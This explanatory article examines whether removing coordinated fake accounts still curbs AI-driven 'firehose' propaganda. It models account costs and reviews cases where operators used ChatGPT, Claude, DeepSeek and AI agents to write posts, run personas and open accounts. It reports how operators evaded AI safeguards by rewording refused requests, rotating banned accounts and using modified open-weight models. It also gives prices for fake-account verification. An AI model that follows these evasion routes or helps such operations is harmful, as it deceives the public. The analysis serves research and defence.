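# Can removing coordinated fake accounts still reduce AI-driven firehosing?

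## What is firehosing, and what did RAND say about turning it off?

Firehosing is a propaganda technique in which a government, party or other organisation sends out very large numbers of messages through many channels, fast and repeatedly, with no commitment to truth or consistency. The name comes from "firehose of falsehood", a phrase that Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews, social scientists at the American policy research institute RAND, applied to Russian propaganda. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (2016), they traced the method back to Russia's 2008 incursion into Georgia and saw it in full use during the annexation of Crimea in 2014. One of their five suggestions for countering it was to turn down the flow itself, partly through stricter enforcement of the terms of service of internet providers and social media services.

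Some of that flow comes from fake accounts, which are social media accounts that misrepresent who runs them, whether a person or software does the posting. In 2016, people wrote these accounts' posts or used software to copy the same text across accounts. Language models, the AI systems that write text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, now do much of the writing. AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out tasks, can also open accounts and post. It is no longer clear that removing fake accounts does what the two researchers hoped.

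### Four features

Paul and Matthews identified four features of Russian propaganda and searched research on persuasion for findings that might explain why each would work. They called their review "concise, but not exhaustive", and much of its evidence comes from consumer research, studies of online ratings and simulated courtrooms. They did not test the propaganda itself on anyone, so the "might" in their subtitle, "Why It Might Work", is justified.

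Firehosing gets its name from the volume of messages it sends across many channels. Russian output included text, video, audio and still images. RT, the state's foreign-language broadcaster, had a budget of more than $300 million a year. Dozens of other news sites hid or played down their ties to Russia, and paid trolls posted in discussion forums and the comment sections of news sites. High volume uses up an audience's attention, buries competing messages, and makes any given person more likely to encounter the message. When people care little about a subject, the number of arguments may sway them more than the quality.

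The output is also rapid, continuous and repetitive. Propagandists who skip fact-checking can publish first, and people tend to hold on to the first account they hear. Repetition also helps propagandists, because people rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Old stories therefore remain useful even after somebody has debunked them. In January 2016, for example, the claim that Poland's president wanted Ukraine to hand back former Polish territory was circulating again.

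Russian propagandists have little or no regard for the truth, though much of their propaganda is partly true. In 2014, a social media campaign falsely reported an explosion and a chemical plume in Louisiana. People short of time judge such reports by surface cues, such as whether a programme looks like the news. Later they may remember the claim but forget its dubious source, which psychologists call the sleeper effect.

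The last feature is a lack of commitment to consistency. Russian sources offered numerous explanations for the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, few of them plausible. Contradictions do hurt persuasion when people scrutinise conflicting messages from the same source, but Paul and Matthews expected the other features to make up for the loss. Using many channels probably helps, because contradictory claims from separate sources look like differences of opinion rather than lies.

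### Counterfeit sources

The multiple-source effect is the finding that matters most for fake accounts. In experiments from the 1980s, the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that several sources persuade better than one, especially when they give different arguments for the same conclusion. People assume that separate sources have separate perspectives, so they give the information more thought. Paul and Matthews add that people find a source more credible when it resembles them, and that when there is a lot of information, they favour what other users say over what experts say.

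Fake accounts make one source look like many. The person or organisation that controls a network of them, called the operator, gives each account a persona with an invented name, photo, biography and set of opinions. A reader who sees a retired miner and a student agreeing about a war takes them for two independent sources, when one operator runs both accounts. When groups of fake accounts work together to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing, platforms call it coordinated inauthentic behaviour. A takedown is a platform's removal of a whole network of linked accounts, rather than single posts. Platforms base takedowns on the deception about who is speaking, so they do not have to decide whether any particular post is true.

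All this depends on the sources looking independent. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022) reviews earlier work in which several sources carried no more weight than one when experimenters told people that the sources had not formed their views separately, for example because they all sat on one committee. Without being told, people often miss the dependence. In the paper's first experiment, 111 participants rated 12 claims, such as that narcissists are more politically engaged, then read four tweets on each claim from four different users and rated it again. In half the trials the users shared four separate news items based on separate data, and in the other half they all shared the same item. Participants moved towards the tweets by about the same amount either way. Independence made a difference only in a later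 version, where the tweets made it clear that the users had relied on the underlying data to reach their view.

In the second experiment, a single user posted all four tweets, and 109 new participants shifted almost exactly as the first group had. This hints that one busy account can have some of the effect of several, though the comparison runs across two separate experiments and four tweets are far fewer than a firehose would produce. The effects of repetition and number of sources are hard to separate. Roggeveen and Johar compared two explanations of why people believe repeated statements. One, which already had strong support, is that the statements feel familiar. The other is that people credit the repetitions to different sources and conclude that several of them agree.

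Researchers also worry that AI will be used to fabricate agreement. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes the combination of language models and autonomous agents as a new stage of information warfare. The 2025 preprint of the same title acknowledges that crude networks of automated accounts already simulate consensus by copying messages, but says a swarm of AI agents can adapt better to its surroundings. The Max Planck Society's press release on the article, *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, identifies this "synthetic consensus" as the main danger. Harkins and Petty's results suggest why it might be. Instead of repeating one argument, as copied text does, a language model can give each persona a different argument for the same conclusion, which was the most persuasive arrangement in their experiments.

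### What a paid troll did in a day

Paul and Matthews based their picture of the paid troll, the human baseline for AI-driven firehosing, on RFE/RL's *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, a March 2015 interview with the blogger Marat Burkhard. He had spent two months at the Internet Research centre in St Petersburg, better known as the troll factory. Shifts lasted 12 hours, two days on and two days off, with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each, or about one every five minutes. The pay was 45,000 rubles a month. At about 15 shifts a month, that is roughly 2,000 comments for about 22 rubles each, or close to 40 US cents at the exchange rate RFE/RL used, not including the cost of managers and the building.

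Burkhard's department of 20 people commented on the municipal forums of Russian towns in teams of three. One member played the villain, who criticised the authorities, and the other two argued back, one with a picture and one with a link. On a typical assignment the team staged this argument on 35 forums, in alphabetical order from Astrakhan. The factory was therefore faking sources as well as comments, including an opponent to make the other two look genuine. Recruits had to submit sample texts and take a test on ideology, and staff who could write in foreign languages earned 65,000 rubles or more. Burkhard's quota seems to have been about normal, since another former employee later told RFE/RL that the quota was around 120 comments a shift.

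Accounts were already disposable. The Moscow Times (2017) quoted a former troll named Baskayev, who said that his accounts were "blocked regularly" even though the factory hid its staff's location behind proxy servers. On one forum he kept 20 accounts, from 20 cities, because he expected to lose all but two to bans. The bans still left him able to post, but they made him open more accounts. How much that hurts an operator today depends on what a replacement account costs.

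### Five suggestions, and the fifth in detail

Paul and Matthews had little faith in rebuttal, and most of their suggestions try to get round it:

1. Do not expect the "squirt gun of truth" to beat the firehose. Where a rebuttal is necessary, warn people when they first meet the falsehood, repeat the correction, and offer another story to fill the gap it leaves.
2. Put "raincoats" on the audience, by getting accurate information out first and exposing how propagandists manipulate people. Sanctions on propaganda that poses as journalism also come under this heading, such as those the British regulator Ofcom imposed on RT.
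3. Work against the effect and leave the message alone. If the aim is to weaken NATO citizens' will to respond to Russian aggression, build support for a response.
4. Compete, with more persuasive information of one's own.
5. Turn the flow off, or at least down.

RAND's fifth suggestion, a single paragraph, is to "use various technical means to turn off (or turn down) the flow". RAND adds that if the firehose is part of active hostilities, or if the effort against propaganda escalates into wider information warfare, then jamming, corrupting or destroying the propagandists' means of broadcasting could reduce their impact. The last sentence lists measures ranging from aggressive enforcement of terms of service to electronic warfare and cyberspace operations, with no condition attached. The natural reading is that the earlier condition applies only to the harsh measures and that a platform can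 enforce its own rules at any time, but the paragraph doesn't make this explicit.

Popular summaries tend to reduce this to "enlist internet providers and platforms". That omits the condition, which is even stricter in the short list of recommendations that accompanied the paper, where Paul and Matthews reserve attacks on "the means of dissemination" for active hostilities. It also changes who acts, since a company can enforce its terms of service with its users without anyone enlisting it. The RAND paragraph doesn't mention fake accounts. Most large platforms prohibit them, so it is fair to read the suggestion as support for takedowns, but that reading extends what the paper says.

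Paul and Matthews give little evidence for their suggestion to turn off the flow. They cite dozens of references for their account of the psychology, but none of their 37 notes is in the paragraph that makes this suggestion. They say only that such measures "could" lower the volume and impact of the propaganda.

Measures at the harsh end of the range have been used at least once. In an article that Brewminate republished, scholars of technology and international relations describe how US Cyber Command cut the troll factory's connection to the outside world on the day of the 2018 midterm elections, to briefly take away Russia's ability to manipulate the vote. They place the operation within a strategy of acting below the level of armed conflict. It would therefore not meet the paper's condition of active hostilities, though it arguably meets the alternative condition, escalation into information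 warfare.

Paul and Matthews also explained that, with so many channels running, taking one off the air or discrediting one voice brings a "proportionately limited yield". If a platform deletes one account from a network of 500, the other 499 can still reinforce each other's posts. A takedown targets all 500 at once, so it avoids this problem with piecemeal removal to the extent that the platform finds most of the network and the operator is slow to rebuild.

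Paul himself put more emphasis on exposing Russian methods and building public resilience, as in *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016), a RAND commentary he co-wrote. A talk that December, which the institute wrote up as *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), addressed how the United States could respond when barring access to compromised channels would be censorship and so violate American values. "It's really tough for us," Paul conceded, and he again recommended protecting audiences with "raincoats."

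### Three meanings of "works"

The paper's wording doesn't distinguish volume from impact, as if a fall in one brought a fall in the other. A claim that removing fake accounts "works" can mean that there are fewer accounts, that people see fewer of their posts, or that the posts influence people less.

The number of accounts removed is the easiest measure to report, because a platform can count what it has deleted, but it is also the weakest. A moderator on Baskayev's forum could have announced a 90 per cent removal rate while Baskayev carried on posting.

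Volume seen depends on reach, which is how many real people see or engage with what an account posts. Burkhard doubted that real people read any of his department's comments. If he was right, deleting them all would have changed very little for the residents of Astrakhan. But the trolls also had to include set keywords for search engines, and RFE/RL noted that the theme of one assignment rose to the top of Yandex, the Russian search engine, even though few other people had commented. People who never opened a municipal forum could come across it there. Removing comments might therefore matter to people searching the news even if it does nothing for a forum's readers.

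Influence means a change in what people believe or do. The multiple-source effect gives some reason to expect removals to reduce influence, since fewer personas mean fewer apparent sources. But laboratory findings about persuasion do not show that a particular campaign influenced anyone, and *From Panic to Policy* (2024), a journal article on the limits of foreign propaganda, reports no consensus among researchers on whether such propaganda is effective. A takedown could remove most of a network and reduce how much of it people see without changing opinion, if the posts were not changing minds before.

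## Which costs of a fake account do language models lower?

An operator pays a set-up cost, S, once for each fake account and a running cost, R, for each day of use. S covers the phone number, email address, internet address, device and filled-in profile that a platform requires before the account will work. R covers writing posts, replying to people and supervising the work. The survival time, T, is the number of days the account stays live before the platform removes it, so it determines how often the operator has to pay S again.

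Language models mostly lower R. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a propagandist needs: a model that someone has built, access to it, a way to spread the content, and an effect on the target. Fake accounts are a way to spread content, and a model that only writes doesn't supply them, though AI agents might help with that.

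| What the operator pays for | Cost | Effect of a language model | What an AI agent might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | S | None | None |
| Email address | S | None | Fills in the sign-up form |
| Internet address | S | None | None |
| Device | S, or R if rented | None | None |
| Profile | S | Writes the biography and opinions | Uploads them and builds up a posting history |
| Writing and replying | R | Removes most of the cost | Chooses when and where to post |
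| Supervision | R | Leaves a person to review posts | Could replace much of the reviewing |

### What a post costs to write

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, estimated how much propagandists would save by using a model to write posts. He took his figures for human writers from job advertisements and press investigations of Russian troll operations, which put pay at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. Random draws from those ranges gave an average cost of 44 cents a post, with extremes of 6 cents and $1.91. Marat Burkhard's comments cost close to 40 cents each, near that average.

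Musser assumed that model-written posts would be about 40 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments by which AI companies bill. At 2023 prices, each post cost between 0.06 and 0.24 cents, and he allowed up to 2.4 cents for operators who ran a model on their own computers. A fully automated campaign was always cheaper to write. But he thought most operators would want somebody to check the posts, so he also modelled a team in which a person does this.

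Let w be the hourly wage, L the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and IC the cost of generating one post. Let α be how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, and p the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use. The team is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

The right-hand side is the cost of a human-written post. The left-hand side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of generating the text, divided by p because the operator also pays for the posts that the reviewer rejects. Generating text costs so little compared with wages that the condition is approximately α > 1/p. If a person reviews four times as fast as they write, the operator breaks even when one post in four is usable.

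Musser had no data on how fast propagandists review posts, so he sampled α from 2 to 10, a range that roughly matched studies of programmers using AI coding tools. Over 10,000 random draws, an operator broke even on average when 25% of the model's posts were usable, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts, roughly two thirds of the writing cost. The interval for those savings runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million because the estimate depends heavily on a few reports about wages and output, nearly all about Russia.

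Musser also considered whether AI companies could cancel the savings by banning propagandists. A banned customer has to sign up again, which he estimated would take a worker half an hour to two hours and cost $6.84 on average. If operators could otherwise only write posts by hand, a company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make its model not worth using. But operators can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, where its developer cannot shut it off. If 70% of an open-weight model's posts were usable, compared with 75% of the company's, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

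These figures use 2023 prices, and human review looks less necessary now than it did then. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, found that small models running on ordinary hardware could write coherent political messages in the voice of a persona, and that software could evaluate the results without human raters. Schroeder and colleagues expect a single operator to be able to run thousands of AI personas with minimal human oversight. If they are right, language models will reduce the work of supervising fake accounts as well as the work of writing for them.

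Lower costs don't guarantee that operators will use the technology. Musser pointed out that the wave of Russian deepfakes analysts had predicted in the 2010s was slow to come. He also suspected that a bureaucracy that rewards departments for their headcount might not want to replace its writers.

His analysis covers only the cost of content. He wrote in a footnote that maintaining a large infrastructure of accounts often costs more than producing the posts, but he left that cost out because he was imagining a propaganda outlet that already had its accounts. The analysis therefore omits much of the cost for a network that keeps losing accounts to takedowns.

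### What an account costs to open

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they let a new user in. Grey-market vendors get round this by keeping banks of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers, receiving the code and passing it on to the customer for a fee. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a study in *Science*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). It tracks the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

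The researchers found 17 vendors selling openly and collected prices and stock levels from four of them between July 2024 and July 2025. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that the index weights its averages by the number of verifications on sale. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that an average verification cost 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X, 11 cents for TikTok, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. By country, the averages were $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, told The Jerusalem Post.

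Better language models don't lower these prices, because writing plays no part in how vendors set them. Beckwith (2025) explains in *New index reveals the economics underlying the online manipulation economy* that a SIM card works only once per platform, so vendors have to keep buying new ones. Prices are highest where SIM cards are expensive or heavily regulated by governments, and also rise where verifications are scarce, people are richer or there are fewer phones per person.

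National prices matter less than they seem to, though. An operator who wants to reach Japanese Facebook users can register the accounts in Russia, and few readers will notice. But Telegram and WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so the operator needs a local number. This would explain why the Cambridge team found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but found no link between price and elections for Facebook or Instagram.

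The list price also understates the cost of an account that works. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference arose because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers, which therefore fail more often than physical SIM cards. If the operator has to pay for failures, a 26-cent verification costs about $1.24 per working account at a 21% success rate, and 29 cents at 90%. Some platforms also ban the internet address after a failed attempt.

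The other parts of S have less evidence behind them:

- **Puzzles.** Many sign-up pages include a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop software. *ProCAPTCHA*, a paper on password security, reports that services which pay people to solve them charge as little as $1 to $3 per 1,000, so this adds a fraction of a cent.
- **Email.** Almost every digital service requires an email address, and DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) describes the large email providers as notoriously lax about fraud.
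- **Devices.** SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, reported that fraudsters could rent a ready-made cloud phone farm for $3,000 a month.

The supply of verifications doesn't seem to be much of a constraint either. Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for Britain and the United States, and one network that police shut down in October 2025 had supported more than 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*.

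The profile is the only part of S that generative AI clearly makes cheaper, because a language model can write a thousand different biographies as easily as one. AI agents may also take over the clicking and typing at sign-up, which could save money for operators who now pay people to do it, but the operators would still need phone numbers.

### The cost of one live account per day

Suppose an operator replaces each account as soon as the platform removes it. An account that survives T days costs S once and R on each of those days, so S + RT in total. Dividing by T gives the cost of keeping one account live for one day:

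cost per live account per day = S/T + R

A daily budget B therefore sustains

N = B / (S/T + R)

accounts. T can be an average. Some accounts may last an hour and others a year, and over a long enough run the formula still holds with the mean lifetime.

The following example assumes a budget B of $1,000 a day, a set-up cost S of $1 and a T of 10 days, all chosen for simplicity. The $1 is well above the price of a phone verification for Facebook and about the same as one for WhatsApp. The 10 days are a guess, not a measured removal rate.

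Musser's averages help explain the values of R. At 44 cents each, $1 a day pays for about two human-written posts, while 2 cents a day pays for two machine-written posts at roughly one cent each, with nobody checking them. The middle value, 30 cents, is what remains of the $1 after a 70% saving, about the best Musser expected with a person still reviewing the posts.

| Who does the writing | R per day | Set-up as share of cost | Accounts sustained | Accounts if T falls to 5 days | Change |
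|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.00 | 9% | 909 | 833 | −8% |
| Model, with human review | $0.30 | 25% | 2,500 | 2,000 | −20% |
| Model, with no review | $0.02 | 83% | 8,333 | 4,545 | −45% |
| Model, if running were free | $0.00 | 100% | 10,000 | 5,000 | −50% |

Replacing people with an unsupervised model makes the network about nine times as large and more sensitive to account removals. When people write the posts, 10 cents of every $1.10 goes to replacing lost accounts, so removing accounts twice as fast barely shrinks the network. With the unsupervised model, replacement takes 10 cents of every 12, so doubling the removal rate shrinks the network by nearly half.

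That is a bigger effect, but after T has halved, the AI network still has 4,545 accounts, five times as many as the human network had before the change. To bring it down to 909, the platform would have to remove accounts after about 22 hours on average instead of 10 days. Or, with T still at 10 days, S would have to rise from $1 to about $10.80, more than twice the average price of a verification in Japan.

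The bottom row of the table shows that further cuts in the price of text soon make little difference. Even if running an account cost nothing, N could not exceed BT/S, which here is 10,000. An operator who has already cut R to 2 cents would gain only 20% more accounts from a free model, but could double the ceiling by doubling T or halving S. Cheap writing therefore raises the total flow, but it also makes survival time and set-up cost matter more than they did when people did the work.

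In *The Rise of Generative AI*, RAND researchers Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view without a formula. They divided social media manipulation into three generations: crude bots that posted human-written text, bots with some humanlike habits and limited computer-generated content, and networks that use generative AI. Second-generation operators had to choose between convincing posts and low labour costs. Generative AI largely removes that trade-off, and the researchers expected it to make astroturfing (faking grassroots support) far cheaper and harder to detect.

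The paper seems to point in two directions on accounts. Early on, it says that the process of getting them "will remain unchanged" and has never been much of a hurdle. Later it says that accounts "may be the new limiting factor", and recommends that platforms make new ones harder to open and work harder at finding and removing fake ones. Both statements can be true because, at the same price per account, opening accounts is not much of a hurdle when it makes up 9% of the cost but can be the limiting factor at 83%.

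The formula contradicts the RAND paper's claim that costs do not increase with scale after the up-front expense of building an AI network. The claim is roughly right for the labour of writing but not for accounts, since each extra account in the example adds 10 cents a day in replacement costs.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the importance of account costs. It estimated what it would cost to rig Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate each other's fact-checks. Maintaining the accounts cost orders of magnitude more than training a model to plan the votes and casting them. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes. Rating a note also takes much less effort than holding a conversation, so the estimate covers a case where running costs are about as low as they can be.

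### Where the formula may mislead

So far only R has changed, but AI may also change S and T. Platforms often caught older networks because their accounts repeated the same text, which language models make unnecessary. Schroeder and colleagues add that varied posting times and realistic profile pictures could get past detectors that look for synchronized accounts. If the survival time T doubled to 20 days, the unsupervised network would grow from 8,333 accounts to about 14,300. If agents also halved S, it would reach about 22,200. Doubling T alone would increase the human network only from 909 accounts to 952.

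AI could shorten T instead. Olejnik found that a persona's design shaped its posts more than the choice of model did, and that the resulting consistency gives detectors something to look for. A network nine times as large also gives a platform more accounts to compare.

R may not fall as far as 2 cents. A phone farm at $3,000 a month costs $100 a day. If it ran 1,000 accounts, which is an assumption because the price alone doesn't tell us the number, it would add 10 cents a day to the cost of each. That is five times the cost of the writing, and it would cut the unsupervised network from 8,333 accounts to 4,545, the same reduction as halving T.

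Operators can also respond to higher account costs by posting more from each account. With 20 machine-written posts a day per account instead of two, R rises to 20 cents and the budget sustains only 3,333 accounts, but together they publish about 67,000 posts a day instead of 17,000. Halving T then reduces the number of posts by 25% instead of 45%. However, the posts come from fewer apparent sources, which weakens the illusion of agreement, and T probably gets shorter because accounts that post constantly attract attention. Some operators might accept these drawbacks because firehosing depends heavily on volume.

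The cost assumed for human-written posts may also be too high. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 200 fake comments, or roughly 5 cents each. That price has to cover the seller's accounts as well as the text. In the worked example, an unsupervised model's posts cost 6 cents each, including the accounts. An operator who wanted only crude comments could already buy them for about that price before the current generation of AI. Language models save more when the comments have to sound like particular people who reply to others.

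The formula also counts all accounts equally, although most new accounts have no audience. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts on sale across 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. Sellers asked a median of $157, and many accounts came with followers and a history of likes that made them look genuine. The asking prices added up to over $64 million, a mean of nearly $1,700 per account, so a small number of accounts cost far more than the rest.

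If S is $157 and T is still 10 days, the $1,000 budget sustains 60 accounts when people write the posts and 64 when a model does. Cheaper writing makes very little difference because almost all the money goes on accounts. Each removal costs the operator $157 instead of $1, so operators who want reach from the first day lose much more in a takedown than those who open bare accounts in bulk.

Operators of fake accounts can also buy reach separately. *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, 2023) describes a large Chinese network on Facebook that used click farms in Vietnam and Brazil to boost its reach and spent about $3,000 on advertisements. More than half a million people followed at least one of its accounts. The network appeared to be run by humans, and its real-world results were marginal. A language model would have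 cut the cost of writing its posts but not the cost of clicks and advertisements.

A fixed budget of $1,000 a day describes a small firm better than a government. Faster removal would force a small operator to run fewer accounts, but a government could pay to replace them. If T fell to 5 days, the AI operator in the example could keep all 8,333 accounts by spending another $833 a day, or about $304,000 a year. Research that Musser cites found that governments had paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

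## How have operators used AI to run fake accounts so far?

Operators first used language models to write posts for fake accounts. Some later used them to choose which posts an account should like or answer, and in 2026 US officials described AI agents that opened the accounts as well. Most of the evidence comes from companies that caught people misusing their services, and each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can read what an operator asked Claude to do but can't follow the campaign once the posts go out. Meta can see the accounts on Facebook and Instagram and their followers, but not the prompts.

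### Writing the posts

Researchers caught one of the earliest known networks because its operator had left ChatGPT's refusals in its posts. In 2023, those refusals often began "as an AI language model". Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter, now X, for that phrase. Most of the tweets came from people quoting the chatbot, but some came from accounts that kept linking to the same few websites, which led the researchers to 1,140 accounts. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), they called the network fox8, after one of the sites. The accounts used stolen photos, promoted cryptocurrency, and replied to and retweeted one another. They averaged fewer than 100 followers each.

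The next well-documented case appears in *Digital Yard Signs* (2024), in which researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub described 686 accounts on X. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times since January of that year, mostly replies supporting Donald Trump and Republican Senate candidates. The researchers could not tell who ran them. The operator began with OpenAI's models and then moved to Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Llama 3 without the usual safeguards, so the switch to models that no company can turn off had begun by 2024.

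The 686 accounts in the Clemson network made only 130,000 posts. Marat Burkhard's quota at the troll factory came to roughly 2,000 comments a month, so eight or nine people working at his pace could have typed that many posts in the same period, but they would have struggled to keep up a separate character for each account.

OpenAI published its first report on the problem in May 2024. According to Michigan Public (2024), operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used the company's tools to write comments in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, draw cartoons and debug code.

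Two years later, some operators were still using AI for much the same tasks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first ("Data Center Bandwagon") wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese, asking for posts that criticised American data centres in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. They then published the posts on several social media platforms. Users in the second ("Tech and Tariffs") asked for short comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media, which suggests that posting was a job for some of them.

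OpenAI has a stake in the debate about data centres because it needs them, but only OpenAI could see the prompts. It banned the ChatGPT accounts, but the fake accounts that carried the posts are on other companies' services, and it is up to those companies to remove them. Neither campaign appears to have been effective, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

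A French advertising agency, LKM Company, did the same kind of work on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces about 70 invented news sites to the agency, which used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them. The agency had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite ideological directions for different audiences, and Anthropic believes the direction depended on who was paying. This fits the lack of commitment to consistency that Paul and Matthews describe, though the motive here seems to have been commercial.

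Anthropic linked the sites to one customer because they shared hosting and, in September 2025, published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. It put the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far content spreads beyond where it started. Category Two here meant the articles had appeared on the network's own sites and accounts but had not spread further.

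Small operators can now produce large amounts of content too. One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, wrote a program that prompted Claude for 15 false headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts at a time. The output fed livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. They went through 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and detection, which would have cost about $200 by Musser's estimate of $6.84 per new account.

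### Running the accounts

To pass for a person, a fake account has to react to other people as well as post, and this takes judgement. In *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for several clients. The operator asked Claude to decide whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore real users' posts, based on the political leanings stored for that persona. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, and Anthropic thought the operator was more interested in lasting relationships than in sudden popularity.

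Documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy, which researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised in August 2025, describe a more ambitious product. GoLaxy would collect social media data, build profiles of individuals, and use models including DeepSeek's to write tailored messages for realistic accounts to deliver. The documents mention work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and files on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing any work on elections. The documents are good evidence of what the firm wanted to offer, but much weaker evidence of what its system did, because they are the firm's own description.

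In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, investigators saw an Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a platform for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia. The software "warmed up" each account so it looked established before use, and kept renewing its cookies and internet address. The company had also loaded census data and millions of voter records so customers could target all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Customers could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should get, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

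In this case, Claude mainly wrote the software that controlled the accounts, and ordinary code could then do the clicking. A program can warm up an account for almost nothing, without the wages a human operator would need, so automation may help accounts survive longer as well as lower running costs. It also limits what Anthropic's ban could achieve, because the software keeps working after its owner loses access to Claude.

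Claude refused some of the company's requests, but the operator reworded them and carried on. Anthropic found the account through its own monitoring and rated this operation Category Two as well. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official, but Anthropic could not check the figures, which came from a company selling views.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes a live network of a similar size. People in Israel, who Meta believes were working for several clients, ran 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Iran. Clusters of automated accounts used a commercial AI model to write comments that fitted each post, so that the main accounts looked popular and the platforms' algorithms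 showed them to more people. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Meta removed all the accounts after its own investigation.

About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, although the operators spent only about $100 on advertising. Meta doesn't say how many of those followers the automated comments brought in, or how many were real people. Still, the case suggests that a language model can lower the cost of reaching people as well as the cost of writing, because comments it writes for almost nothing can do some of what a click farm does.

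### Opening the accounts

On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents to run influence campaigns on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, developers built the agents on open-weight Chinese models, which they modified to evade safeguards that verify users. Hundreds of agents then opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false information about politics and current events. US intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and the Israeli ones to two private firms.

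US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In The Express Tribune's shorter account, *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), the agents handled "nearly" the entire process. The difference matters for estimating the set-up cost. The weaker wording fits at least one of the campaigns better, because its operator had bought its accounts.

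That operator was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran on a DeepSeek model and controlled about 1,000 accounts, which posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's elections. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told The New York Times that the firm does not run influence campaigns and that this work was "defensive research and testing" to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He also said the agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

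Whether or not this was an experiment meant to favour nobody, people were reading comments from fake accounts. Posting on both sides fits such an experiment, but neither the posts nor the label shows that it was one, because the troll factory also staged both sides of an argument and the Istanbul company presented its platform as a tool against disinformation.

Sellek said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. At that rate, each working account costs ten times the asking price, which would shrink the unsupervised AI network in the earlier worked example almost to the size of the human one. One firm's bad purchase doesn't establish a market rate, and in the remarks The Jerusalem Post carried, Sellek did not say why the other 9,000 failed. But the purchase does show that an operator with capable agents can still be short of accounts.

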